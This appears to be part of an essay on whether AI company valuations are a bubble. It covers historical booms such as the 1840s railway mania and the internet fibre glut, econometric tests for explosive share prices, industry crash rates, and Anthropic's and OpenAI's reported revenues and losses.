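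Some customers have already moved part of their work to cheaper Chinese models. A frontier lab can respond by releasing a better model and charging more for it, but it has to pay to train that model and may have to do the same again when competitors catch up. The required profit would then be much harder to reach. Cutting the profit margin from 30 to 15 percent raises the growth Anthropic needs from 27 to 36 percent a year.

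Competition does not always erode high profits quickly. Pástor and Veronesi found that a group of American drug companies averaged profits of about 25 percent of book value for 45 years, and that a group of sweet and soft-drink companies averaged 24 percent for 36 years. Patents protect drug companies, and familiar brands protect soft-drink makers. A frontier lab might have similar protection if its customers build their software around its models, or if few competitors can afford enough compute to keep up. But rapid AI progress, which some investors cite as a reason to buy, may not benefit the lab they invest in, because it can make that lab's best model obsolete within months.

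### What would count against the bet

A crash would not refute the view that high AI prices are a reasonable bet, since a reasonable bet can lose. Past industry booms fit this view fairly well. Wang and Chen cite evidence that steep price rises made crashes more likely but did not necessarily lower average returns.

Volatility is a better test. If uncertainty explains high prices, the most expensive AI shares should also have the most volatile returns. Pástor and Veronesi found this pattern among 2,691 Nasdaq companies in 2000. The argument would be hard to reconcile with AI shares that stayed expensive while their prices barely moved, or with prices that held steady after several years of revenue growth well below what those prices required.

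Another sign would be prices that respond to things that don't affect profit. During the internet boom, Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found that companies' shares jumped when they added ".com" to their names, whether or not they did much business online. Investors can learn little about future growth from a new name. If shares in ordinary companies jumped after they added "AI" to their names, contagion would explain the rise better than uncertainty.

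The economist Owen Lamont has proposed four signs of a bubble: high valuations, a widespread belief that prices are too high but will keep rising, money flowing in from small investors, and companies selling large numbers of new shares. The last sign matters because a company's owners often know more than outsiders and have good reason to sell when the price is too high. According to Fortune (2026), Lamont said in February 2026 that the AI boom was not a bubble because this sign was missing. He found the shortage of new listings "baffling" and thought more might come later in the year.

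Companies have since sold shares on a large scale. SpaceX's listing in June raised a record sum, SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July, and Anthropic broke SpaceX's record in November, according to an Associated Press story in The Straits Times. Alphabet's share sale in June was larger still. Lamont's missing sign has therefore appeared if it is measured by the amount of money raised, but a few giant share sales are still very different from 1999, when more than 400 companies listed. AI companies also need money for compute, so they have a reason to sell shares even if their share prices aren't too high.

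## The case that overbuilding is worth the investors' losses

On the costly build-out view, society will gain more from the AI boom than investors lose. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos took roughly this position at a conference in Turin in October 2025. *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (Paoli, 2025) reports that he agreed AI was in a bubble but expected "gigantic" benefits from it. He called it an industrial bubble rather than a financial one. The Hill reports that he compared it with the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, in which investors "all lost money" but society gained several life-saving drugs.

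Bezos has a stake in the question, since Amazon is one of the largest builders of data centres. But Carlota Perez and William Janeway, who both study how finance shapes new technologies, made similar arguments long before the AI boom.

### Why cautious investors may build too little

Investors judge a project by what it will pay them, although most of its value may go to other people. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Suppose a $100 project creates $1,000 of value and its investors receive 3.7 percent of that. They get back $37 and lose $63, while everyone else gains $963. Cautious investors would not fund the project, but overexcited ones might, and society would be $900 better off.

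Nordhaus's figure is for new ideas, which rivals can copy. A data-centre owner can turn away anyone who doesn't pay, so it should keep a larger share of the value it creates. If it kept 30 percent, cautious investors would fund any project costing $100 and worth more than $333 to society. A bubble would then be useful only for projects worth between $100 and $333, and it might also fund many worth less than $100.

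Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, gives a different reason for underbuilding. A new infrastructure network usually has to cover most of its territory before it works well, so its owners spend heavily for years before they earn much. Investors who want dividends may be unwilling to wait. In a bubble, people buy shares to resell them quickly, so they care less about how long the network takes to make money. On this view, the same feedback that makes the shares too expensive also raises the money for the network.

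Hobart and Huber (2024) argue in *Boom* that bubbles also get people to act at the same time. For example, a power company may not want to build a connection for a data centre that has no chips, and a chip maker may not want to expand before there are data centres to buy its chips. If both are convinced that AI will be enormous, they may both start building now.

Hobart and Huber use the word "bubble" loosely. They count the Apollo programme as the product of one, although the US government paid for it and nobody could buy shares in it. Bayesian Investor's *Boom* (2024), a review of their book, calls their claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", partly because they redefined the term. They do distinguish useful "inflection" bubbles from damaging "mean-reversion" bubbles, such as the one in subprime mortgages, according to Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*. But an inflection bubble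 depends on a vision of a different future, and investors can't be sure that the vision will come true.

### Installation, crash and deployment

Perez identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, each with two main periods. During installation, which lasts two or three decades, investors fund competing companies and new infrastructure, and their excitement ends in a bubble and a crash. During deployment, businesses throughout the economy learn to use what the boom left behind, and growth becomes steadier.

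The crash helps bring about deployment because heavy losses and exposed fraud push governments to restrain speculation. Companies with long-term plans then regain control of investment from financiers. Perez argues this step failed after the internet crash of 2000. Losses were concentrated in technology shares, the recession was short, and governments left finance largely unrestrained, so a larger bubble followed and burst in 2007–2008.

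Perez does not count AI as a sixth revolution. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she compares it to plastics, which transformed many industries partway through the age of mass production. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) quotes her as saying, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." She also warned that the end of the AI bubble could trigger "gigantic instability".

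The article places AI in the installation phase of the computing revolution, which Perez dates from 1971. That phase would now be 55 years old, about twice as long as in her scheme. The scheme describes past booms better than it predicts the next stage of this one, because it is based on only five revolutions and its dates are so flexible.

### Britain's railway mania of the 1840s

By 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and England's network already connected almost all its major cities. Good harvests, low interest rates and rising railway dividends then set off a rush to build more. Parliament approved about 9,800 miles of new lines between 1844 and 1848, and companies had built a little over half of that by 1852. The figures below come from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

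| Year | Miles open | Capital invested so far | Yearly revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,148 | £77.5 million | £5.0 million | £2,328 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £167.3 million | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8 million | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
| 1854 | 8,054 | £286.1 million | £19.3 million | £2,396 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £348.1 million | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

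Between 1844 and 1850, investors put in another £168 million and the network tripled in length. In 1847, railway investment was 7.3 percent of everything Britain produced. The same share of a $30 trillion economy would be $2.2 trillion, almost three times the AI-related capital spending that Goldman Sachs expects in 2026.

An index of railway shares fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and late 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had originally cost £50 and once reached £120. By the end of 1849 they were worth £20.

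Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that overexpansion caused the losses and that fraud only hid them for a while. Many people had blamed fraud, especially by the railway promoter George Hudson. Promoters had promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and earn revenue of £2,000 a mile each year. Investors expected running costs to take 40 percent of revenue, which would have left a yearly profit of £1,200 a mile, or 6 percent of the cost. The lines actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, and running costs took about half of that revenue. At the middle of those ranges, the yearly profit was about £625 on £35,000, or 1.8 percent.

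Construction continued after investors had lost their enthusiasm, because finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it for none. Customers eventually came, and by 1854 revenue per mile was back above its 1844 level, on a network almost four times as long.

This is good evidence that people used the extra track, but the mania should get credit only for the lines it added, because the main cities already had railways. Some of those lines duplicated each other. The historian William Quinn told Harford that Britain ended up with a badly designed network that still causes problems, whereas central planners laid out the railways in much of Europe.

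### The internet boom and its unused fibre

Between 1997 and the peak in 2000, technology companies grew from 12 to 35 percent of the American stock market's value, according to Perez. The Nasdaq then fell 78 percent by October 2002. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more* reports that seven leading technology companies of the time, including Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, together lost investors 60 percent over the next ten years.

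Much of the physical overbuilding was in telecommunications. American companies spent $90 billion between 1997 and 2001 on about 39 million miles of fibre-optic cable, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2002). That distance probably counts each glass strand in a cable separately. In a presentation on the crash, Odlyzko lists among the myths of the boom the belief that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold in a year.

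Traffic grew, but not fast enough to fill the new cables. Total revenue from telecom services kept rising even during the crash. Growing revenue at AI companies would therefore not rule out a crash among their suppliers.

Estimates of the share of fibre that lay unused ranged from 80 percent, in Channel Futures (2001), to 95 percent, in The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Companies had often run out of money before they could connect the cables to nearby homes and offices. One research firm thought demand might use up the spare fibre by 2004, but much of it was still dark years later. More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, and builders laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the decade, according to Communications of the ACM. In 2011 they installed 19 million miles in the United States, the most since 2000.

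The old cables became the backbone of the modern internet. Stratechery argues that the internet could be effectively free because the builders' bankruptcies had made the fibre almost free. Bankruptcy did let new owners buy networks cheaply, but the glut of fibre would have pushed prices down anyway. An owner with unused cables gains by accepting any price above the cost of running them, however much it paid to lay them.

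### What would survive an AI crash

A bubble leaves society with more value if the assets it funds last until people find good uses for them. The lifetimes below are rough estimates of how long each asset stays useful.

| Asset | Useful life | What a new owner could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Railway track | Many decades, with repairs | Run more trains |
| Optical fibre | 25 years or more | Send more data by replacing the equipment at each end |
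| Data-centre buildings | 20 to 40 years | Install newer chips, if the cooling is adequate |
| Power connections | About 40 years | Supply newer chips or another industry |
| AI chips | Three to six years | Rent out compute cheaply |
| Trained models | Months to a few years | Run or copy them at little cost |
| Skilled staff | A career | Hire them for other work |

Suppose one company spends $100 on fibre that lasts 30 years, and another spends $60 on chips that last five years and $40 on buildings and power connections that last 30. All of these assets lose value steadily, and a crash leaves them idle for their first five years. After that, the fibre is worth $83, the buildings and power connections are worth $33, and the chips are worth nothing.

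The chips may still work after five years, but newer ones can do the same job with less electricity. Once the full cost of using a new chip is lower than the cost of powering an old one, the old chip is not worth running even if it is free. Old fibre, by contrast, can carry more data when better equipment is installed at each end.

In *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, Janeway (2025) asks whether a bubble pays for something that could raise productivity, and whether the money comes from shareholders or lenders. Past technologies often took decades to find their best uses. Janeway notes that American railway construction began in 1828, but mail-order shopping, which he considers the railways' most important application, began in 1872. Factories took about 50 years to get large productivity gains from electricity. If AI took that long, today's chips would be scrap before the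 gains arrived.

Spare AI chips may become useful sooner than spare fibre did. Unused fibre often lacked a connection to the customer, but anyone with internet access can already use a data centre. If a crash made compute cheap, universities and start-ups could use the spare chips within weeks. Several years of cheap experiments might be worth a great deal, even though the chips would not last.

A trained model doesn't wear out, although better models soon overtake it. If its owner publishes it, anybody can keep using it. If a frontier lab goes bankrupt, its creditors may prefer to sell the model to a single buyer, so the public would not necessarily get access to it. Staff knowledge is harder to keep private, because people take what they have learned to their next employers.

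Janeway himself doubts that the AI boom is the productive kind. In FA Magazine (2025), he suggested that an early crash might help by stopping some data centres before they became useless, and that a productive bubble would probably come years later. His doubts about AI's usefulness rested partly on a 2025 survey in which 95 percent of companies' pilot projects were failing. That evidence is now old. Models and their sales have improved a great deal since, but his concern about lenders has become more pressing.

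### Whether the histories are fairly chosen

Someone who thinks bubbles leave useful things behind would naturally cite railways, electricity and the internet rather than tulips and subprime mortgages. Gensler warns of a recession using the same three booms that Janeway cites.

Janeway can reply that his question about productivity excludes tulips and houses in advance, so he isn't choosing cases by how they turned out. That is fair, but some railway booms that pass his test had disappointing results. Odlyzko told Harford that the British railway mania of the 1860s was a disaster for investors and that its benefits to society may not have outweighed their losses. By contrast, *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the wildly speculative railway mania of the 1830s as profitable for investors in the end.

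A study of the whole economy avoids some of this selection. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Economic Growth*, Guerron-Quintana, Hirano and Jinnai (2022) fitted a model to American data and estimated that the internet and housing bubbles permanently raised output by almost 2 percentage points. In their model, a bubble encourages investment once it arrives, but the expectation of future bubbles discourages it, so the economy might have grown faster if people had expected none. The estimate also includes the housing bubble, which Janeway considers unproductive, so it only weakly supports the argument about infrastructure.

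### Who bears the losses

Brontë chose to buy railway shares, but a shop worker who loses a job in the recession after a crash made no such choice. That worker doesn't benefit from society's total gain unless somebody shares it. *Bubbly Recessions* (Biswas, Hanson and Phan, 2020) shows how a bubble can harm people who never invested in it. In the paper's model, a bubble causes excessive investment, and wages do not fall easily when it bursts, so employers hire fewer people and output can drop below its pre-bubble path.

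Judge (2026), who studies finance and democracy at Berkeley, worries about a government bailout of AI's creditors. He adds that people could suffer even if the boom succeeds, because AI companies may have to replace workers on an unprecedented scale to repay trillions of dollars of debt.

Defenders of productive bubbles reply that losses stay mostly with investors if borrowing is limited. Quinn points out that banks largely stayed out of the railway mania of the 1840s, which limited the damage. Janeway makes a similar point about the internet boom. This argument supports overbuilding funded by shareholders, but AI companies are increasingly borrowing. The Globe and Mail puts the large cloud companies' debt financing at about $570 billion in 2026. *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania* (Rajan, 2026) also warns about the growing use of debt.

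### Whether faster is better

Much of what a bubble builds would have been built eventually without one. Suppose a network gives society $10 of benefits a year for 50 years, and a bubble brings it forward by five years. Only about $50 of the $500 in benefits is due to the bubble. If the bubble also wasted $60 on duplicate lines, society would have been better off waiting.

Hobart and Huber could answer that this leaves out later inventions. Building railways earlier also brought mail-order shopping earlier, and if AI speeds up medical research, a five-year delay could mean many more deaths. But getting a technology early is valuable only if it does more good than harm, and AI could do more harm than good if its capabilities advance faster than safety work.

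Perez puts less weight on speed. She thinks computing could already have brought a golden age if governments had steered investment towards greener and more widely shared growth, but "while the technologies are there, the politics are not". If she is right, building data centres sooner will not by itself bring the golden age closer.

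## What statistical tests of AI share prices show

The word-of-mouth view is that AI shares rose because earlier rises drew in new buyers. If so, gains should tend to lead to larger gains. Several groups have run statistical tests for this pattern on the past share prices of the largest AI companies, and their results conflict.

### Random walks and explosive prices

The tests use a regression, a calculation that estimates how one quantity depends on another. Here it estimates how today's price, or often its logarithm, depends on yesterday's:

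Today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + chance

If δ is exactly 1, the price is a random walk. It may drift upwards over the years, but yesterday's rise does not help predict today's change. If δ is above 1, each rise tends to lead to a larger one, and economists call the price explosive. If δ is below 1, the rises tend to shrink. The table shows three shares that start at $60 and gain $1 in the first month, with chance left out.

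| Month | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1 | δ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $61.00 | $61.00 | $61.00 |
| 3 | $62.71 | $63.00 | $63.31 |
| 12 | $67.18 | $72.00 | $81.38 |
| 24 | $69.20 | $84.00 | $148.50 |

After three months, the highest and lowest prices differ by only 60 cents, which ordinary price swings would hide. Researchers therefore need to know how high an estimate of δ could be by chance. They simulate thousands of random walks, estimate δ for each, and set a threshold that perhaps 5 percent of the estimates exceed.

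A bubble in the accounting sense has to grow at the return investors require, so it tends to make the price explosive. Word of mouth may not have this effect. With a feedback strength of 0.9, feedback causes most of the total rise, but each wave of buying adds less than the one before, as in the δ = 0.9 column, so a researcher would find nothing explosive. The tests can detect word of mouth only when it is strong enough for each wave of buying to exceed the last.

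### How researchers date a bubble

One regression over a long period can miss a bubble, because the fall after the peak offsets the acceleration before it. In 2011 Phillips, Wu and Yu introduced a recursive test to avoid this problem. It estimates δ from a short run of prices, then estimates it again each time one more observation is added. The test dates the start of the bubble to the first time the result rises above the threshold, and the end to when the result falls back below.

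Phillips, Shi and Yu published a version in 2015 that also varies the start date. To test for a bubble in December 2025, a researcher with monthly prices since 1975 would run the regression on every period ending in that month, from the full 51 years down to about the last 50 months, and keep the strongest result. This method keeps decades of calm prices from masking a recent acceleration, and it can detect several bubbles in one series.

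### Results for AI companies

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied the 2015 test to the Nasdaq and to the shares of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Their data ran from January 2017 to January 2025, and they adjusted the individual shares for movements in the market and in each company's industry. They found bubbles at some point in the Nasdaq and all seven shares. From December 2022, as the AI boom began, they found bubbles in the Nasdaq and every share except Apple's.

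Most of these bubbles were barely explosive, with estimates of δ generally close to 1. Growth was more clearly explosive only for Nvidia and Tesla in 2017–2021, largely before the AI boom. A follow-up paper, *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), still reports exuberance in most of the seven companies, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia.

Sarkar and Wells (2026) argue in *Is There an AI Bubble?* that the 2011 test gives too many false alarms because it assumes that the typical size of price changes stays the same. Suppose a share moves $1 up or down each day at random. It can gain $12 in 12 days only by rising every day, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance. If the daily move grows to $3, the share can gain $12 by rising four days in a row, which has a 1 in 16 chance. A researcher who set the threshold using the calm period would probably mistake this run of luck for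 explosive growth.

Sarkar and Wells therefore simulated random walks whose volatility changes over time, and set their threshold at a level that one in ten of them exceeds. A share also has to stay above the threshold for two consecutive months to count as the start of a bubble. They applied this test and the 2011 test to 12 companies: the same seven plus TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir.

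For 2022–2026, the 2011 test detects a bubble in every company's share price except Tesla's. The new test detects bubbles in six companies: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Micron, Broadcom and Palantir. The gap is wider for 2018–2020, when the 2011 test detects bubbles in ten of 11 companies and the new test detects one only in Tesla. Sarkar and Wells reasonably doubt that nearly every large technology company was in a bubble in both periods.

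Three of the bubbles were still going when the data ended in 2026. TSMC's had begun in September 2025, and Alphabet's and Micron's in October. The evidence is weaker for Alphabet and TSMC than for Micron. Sarkar and Wells also calculated a 95 percent range for each company's δ over 2022–2026, and only Micron's was entirely above 1. The others included 1, so a random walk remains possible for those companies, although an estimate covering four years could understate a bubble that began near the end.

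The paper's charts date Nvidia's bubble from January to August 2024, but its discussion of the results dates it from November 2023 to September 2024. The difference matters because Sarkar and Wells treat the match between the longer period and Nvidia's profit announcements as support for their method. By the longer dating, the bubble began after surprisingly good results in November 2023 and ended after the August 2024 results, when forecasts were no longer rising as fast. Investors who were simply updating their profit forecasts would have produced the same pattern.

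In this method, a bubble can end without a crash. The threshold for the end is five times as high as the threshold for the start, so weaker acceleration can end a bubble even if the price keeps rising. Nvidia's shares reached about $147 in November 2024, after both of the paper's end dates.

Later prices do not clearly support the test either. TSMC, which according to the test was still in a bubble, was worth about $1.80 trillion in March 2026 and $1.86 trillion in mid-November. Nvidia, whose bubble had supposedly ended two years earlier, fell from $4.49 trillion to $3.6 trillion over the same period, partly because of a scandal that no test of past prices could have predicted. Chip makers' shares as a group kept rising until June and then fell sharply, but Micron's may have done better or worse.

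Sarkar and Wells found no bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole in 2020–2026, but in older data they found one from April 1995 to September 2000. An investor who sold at the start date would have missed almost five years of rising prices, and the end date came six months after the peak. The recent result is not conclusive, because in one set of simulations their test detected the start of a bubble only 66 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 76 percent for the 2011 test.

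### Explosive prices without a bubble

Fast-growing profits can also make a price explosive. Suppose a company has a steady business worth $50 and will pay its shareholders an extra $100 once, in ten years. If investors require a return of 15 percent a year, that payment is worth about $25 today, so the share trades at about $75. The payment's value rises by 15 percent a year and becomes a larger part of the price, so the share price rises faster each year, by 5.0 percent in the first, 5.4 percent in the second and 9.5 percent in the tenth, when it reaches $150. After the payment, the price drops to $50. The chart looks like a bubble and a crash, although every investor valued the share correctly throughout.

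In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated bubble-free markets in which a new technology temporarily raised dividend growth. The 2015 bubble test should have given a false alarm in 5 percent of the simulations. It did so in 93 percent when applied to share prices, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of price to dividends.

They then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. They estimated how the Nasdaq moved with patents, productivity and investment in information technology from 2006 to 2019, used that estimate to predict the index up to December 2025, and tested whether the gap between actual and predicted prices was explosive. It was not, and the Nasdaq was on average about 17 percent below the prediction. When they did the same for the internet boom, the gap was explosive from December 1999 to March 2000,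 but only narrowly, and it was not explosive in several other versions of the calculation.

This is some evidence against a bubble in the Nasdaq, but the AI boom pays for much of the investment that the method treats as a fundamental. In the estimates for 2006–2019, a 10 percent increase in information-technology investment raises the predicted index by about 23 percent. If overpriced shares lead companies to build data centres that nobody needs, the extra building raises the predicted index and hides some of the overpricing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result does not rule out a bubble. A version with nine measures instead of three did give an explosive gap, again by a narrow margin.

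Chen and colleagues also tested the seven companies, using each one's revenue and research spending to allow for technology. The table compares their results with those of the other two groups.

| Company | Basele and colleagues, from December 2022 | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 | Chen and colleagues, before adjustment | Chen and colleagues, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Explosive | Explosive | Explosive | No |
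| Amazon | Explosive | No | No | No |
| Apple | No | No | No | Explosive |
| Meta | Explosive | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Explosive | No | Explosive | No |
| Nvidia | Explosive | Explosive | Explosive | No |
| Tesla | Explosive | No | Explosive | Explosive |

No company gets the same result in every column. Apple is the only one without a bubble in Basele and colleagues' results for the AI boom. In Chen and colleagues' results, Apple had no explosive results before their adjustment, but it was one of only two companies that had them afterward. That may be because the adjustment works badly for Apple. Revenue and research spending accounted for 41 percent of the variation in its share price before 2020, compared with at least 74 percent for the five companies with no explosive results after the adjustment.

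The results also depend on the period tested. Using Nasdaq prices from 1975 to 2005, Chen and colleagues found a brief explosive episode in May 1996. When they extended the data to 2025, the episode disappeared because the thresholds depend on the length of the series. Using the 2015 test on the longer series, they found no explosive episode during the AI boom, even before adjusting for technology. Basele and colleagues had found a bubble using the same test on the same index.

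### What happened after other industries doubled

Researchers can also ask what usually follows a very large price rise, instead of looking for explosive growth. Fama defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable fall, and he has argued that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the fall. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this by finding every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50 percent over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump.

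They found 40 cases. In 21 of them the industry crashed, meaning its shares fell at least 40 percent from some point in the next two years. Yet the average return across all 40 was 7 percent in the first year and zero over two years, about the same as the market's. The industries that crashed lost an average of 42 percent over the two years, and the rest gained 46 percent. Fama was therefore roughly right about average returns, but the risk of a crash was much higher than the 14 percent chance an average American industry had in any two-year period.

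The risk also grew with the size of the rise.

| Rise over two years, at least | American cases | Crashed | International cases | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Someone who correctly predicted a crash could still have lost money betting on it. Software shares met the criteria in March 1999, rose another 59 percent over the next 11 months and then fell 60 percent. Across the 21 crashes, prices rose an average of 30 percent more before they peaked.

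Industries that crashed had differed beforehand from those that did not. Their volatility was more likely to have increased, more of their companies had sold new shares, their prices had risen more abruptly, and their newer companies had gained more than older ones. The whole market had also become more expensive relative to profits. Heavy trading, which Barberis and colleagues found in four famous bubbles, was common in both groups, so it is not a reliable warning. Fast sales growth did not protect American industries from a crash, though it helped somewhat to predict the outcome in other countries.

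These figures are less certain than they appear in the table. Even if the 40 American cases were independent, the 53 percent crash rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Nine of the 21 crashes followed price rises that first met Greenwood and colleagues' criteria in 1928–1929 or 1999–2000, so a few market-wide episodes strongly influence the result. The similar crash rate abroad supports the estimate, but many of those cases belong to the same worldwide booms.

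Strategists at Ned Davis Research, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Chip Stocks Meet Harvard's Criteria for a Bubble* (2025), said that American chip makers met the criteria in December 2025. Based on the American record, their shares had about an even chance of crashing by December 2027. The 24 percent fall by October 2026 was too small to count as a crash.

Analysts have also applied the criteria to individual companies in the S&P 500. Sherwood News' *Chip stocks are in a bubble, at least by this definition* reports that 29 companies met them on 30 October 2025, compared with 46 at the peak in 2000. The analysts considered 18 of the 29 to be AI-related, and Nvidia was the only one of the seven large technology companies on the list. Greenwood and colleagues measured crash rates for whole industries, so the 53 percent figure does not apply to single companies.

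The warning signs for AI are mixed. Greenwood and colleagues counted how many companies in an industry were selling new shares, not how much they raised, so a giant listing such as Anthropic's counts only once. In March 1999, 48 percent of software companies had listed or issued at least 5 percent more shares in the previous year. Gains in AI shares up to 2025 went largely to profitable, established companies, whereas newer companies tended to lead the rises that ended in crashes.

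Researchers also use log-periodic models to try to predict when a crash will come. They look for a price that rises faster than any constant percentage rate, with swings that come closer together as a critical date approaches. Wang and Chen include these models among their proposed tests for AI shares but warn that they need careful calibration. The usual version has seven adjustable numbers, including the critical date, so a researcher can fit it to many price histories that did not end in a crash. Its best-known forecasts have a mixed record. In July 2009 the physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues warned that the rise in Chinese shares was about to end, and the Shanghai market began a steep fall in early August. But in 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou had forecast a severe fall in American shares lasting into the first half of 2004, and the S&P 500 rose by about a quarter in 2003.

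### Word of mouth and private companies

None of these tests can identify word of mouth as the cause of explosive prices. A price can become explosive because people copy friends who have made money, because extrapolators react to past prices, or because investors keep learning that AI revenue is growing faster than they expected. Sarkar and Wells explain Alphabet's bubble partly by the strong performance of its cloud business, and Micron's by a shortage of the memory chips that AI needs. Both explanations are reasons for a higher fundamental value as much as for investor enthusiasm.

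The tests also leave out the companies where feedback might be strongest. OpenAI has no daily share price, and a private company's valuation may change only a few times a year. Investors set three valuations for Anthropic between March 2025 and February 2026, which is far too few for a regression. Anthropic's shares now trade daily, but by early December 2026 they had only about a dozen closing prices. The shortest series Sarkar and Wells used to set their thresholds had 100 observations.

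## How much AI revenue is real and who pays it

Statistical tests of share prices can't distinguish investors who copy each other from those responding to growing sales, but company accounts provide evidence about the sales. The comparison with earlier bubbles would be strong if AI companies' own investors supplied most of their revenue, but it is weaker if outside customers are paying for something they use.

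### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's sales are better documented than OpenAI's because Anthropic has published a prospectus with detailed accounts, as companies must before listing their shares in the United States. It filed an updated version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 2 November. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures deserve more trust than leaks to reporters, although the 2026 results are unaudited.

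The 2026 figures below come from the prospectus, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic*. The 2025 losses come from a Reuters review of an earlier draft, which Dina (2026) summarises in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Non-cash revaluation within the net loss |
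|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $42 billion | about $34 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion | $72.4 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $23.3 billion | $21.9 billion |

A lab can inflate its sales by charging less than its costs and having investors cover the operating loss, which is the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeds revenue. Anthropic did this on a large scale in 2025, when revenue covered only 36 percent of its operating costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, and in the third quarter revenue covered 97 percent of operating costs.

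Anthropic said it returned to a loss mainly because it rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and took $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. It still made an adjusted profit, which excludes the donation charges and employees' pay in shares, of 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But pay in shares is a real cost to existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company, so the small operating loss is the better measure.

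Anthropic had also kept $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors, as Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### Why a rising valuation produced a loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about three times its revenue. About 91 percent of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and similar financing.

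Suppose a company borrows $10 when its shares are worth $1 each, and the lender may take ten shares instead of repayment. If the shares rise to $3, the company owes shares worth $30. It reports a $20 loss, although it has paid nobody any cash and its business is no worse. Further rises in the share price would add to the loss, and a later fall would produce a paper profit.

The note does have a cost for existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. If there are 90 other shares, the lender gets a tenth of a $300 company for only $10. Anthropic's valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price was "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), meaning that it included shares the company had promised but not yet issued. An investor who divides that figure by the diluted number of shares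 has already allowed for the notes, and would count their cost twice by also subtracting the paper losses.

The same rise in Anthropic's valuation increased the reported profits of companies that own its shares. Amazon added about $50.5 billion to the value of its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to a company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nobody paid Amazon this money either. If investors bought Amazon shares because of the gain, enthusiasm for one AI company would have raised the share price of another without any new sales.

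### Why OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and its own statements. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, and that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. On those figures, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent $1.03 even without adjustments. In 2025, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts that Zitron obtained and capefearadvisors discusses in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

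In September 2026, many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios later reported that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, while OpenAI's usual figure does not. The change from $70 billion to $50 billion therefore came mainly from the counting method, not from a loss of customers.

When a bank buys $100 of an AI lab's services through a cloud company, the cloud company might keep $20 and pass $80 to the lab. The lab would report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under gross counting, or $80 of revenue under net counting, and would end up with $80 either way. The difference in reported revenue is larger when the partner keeps most of the money. If partners sold $25 billion of a lab's services and passed on only a fifth, the lab's reported revenue would be $20 billion higher under gross counting than under net counting.

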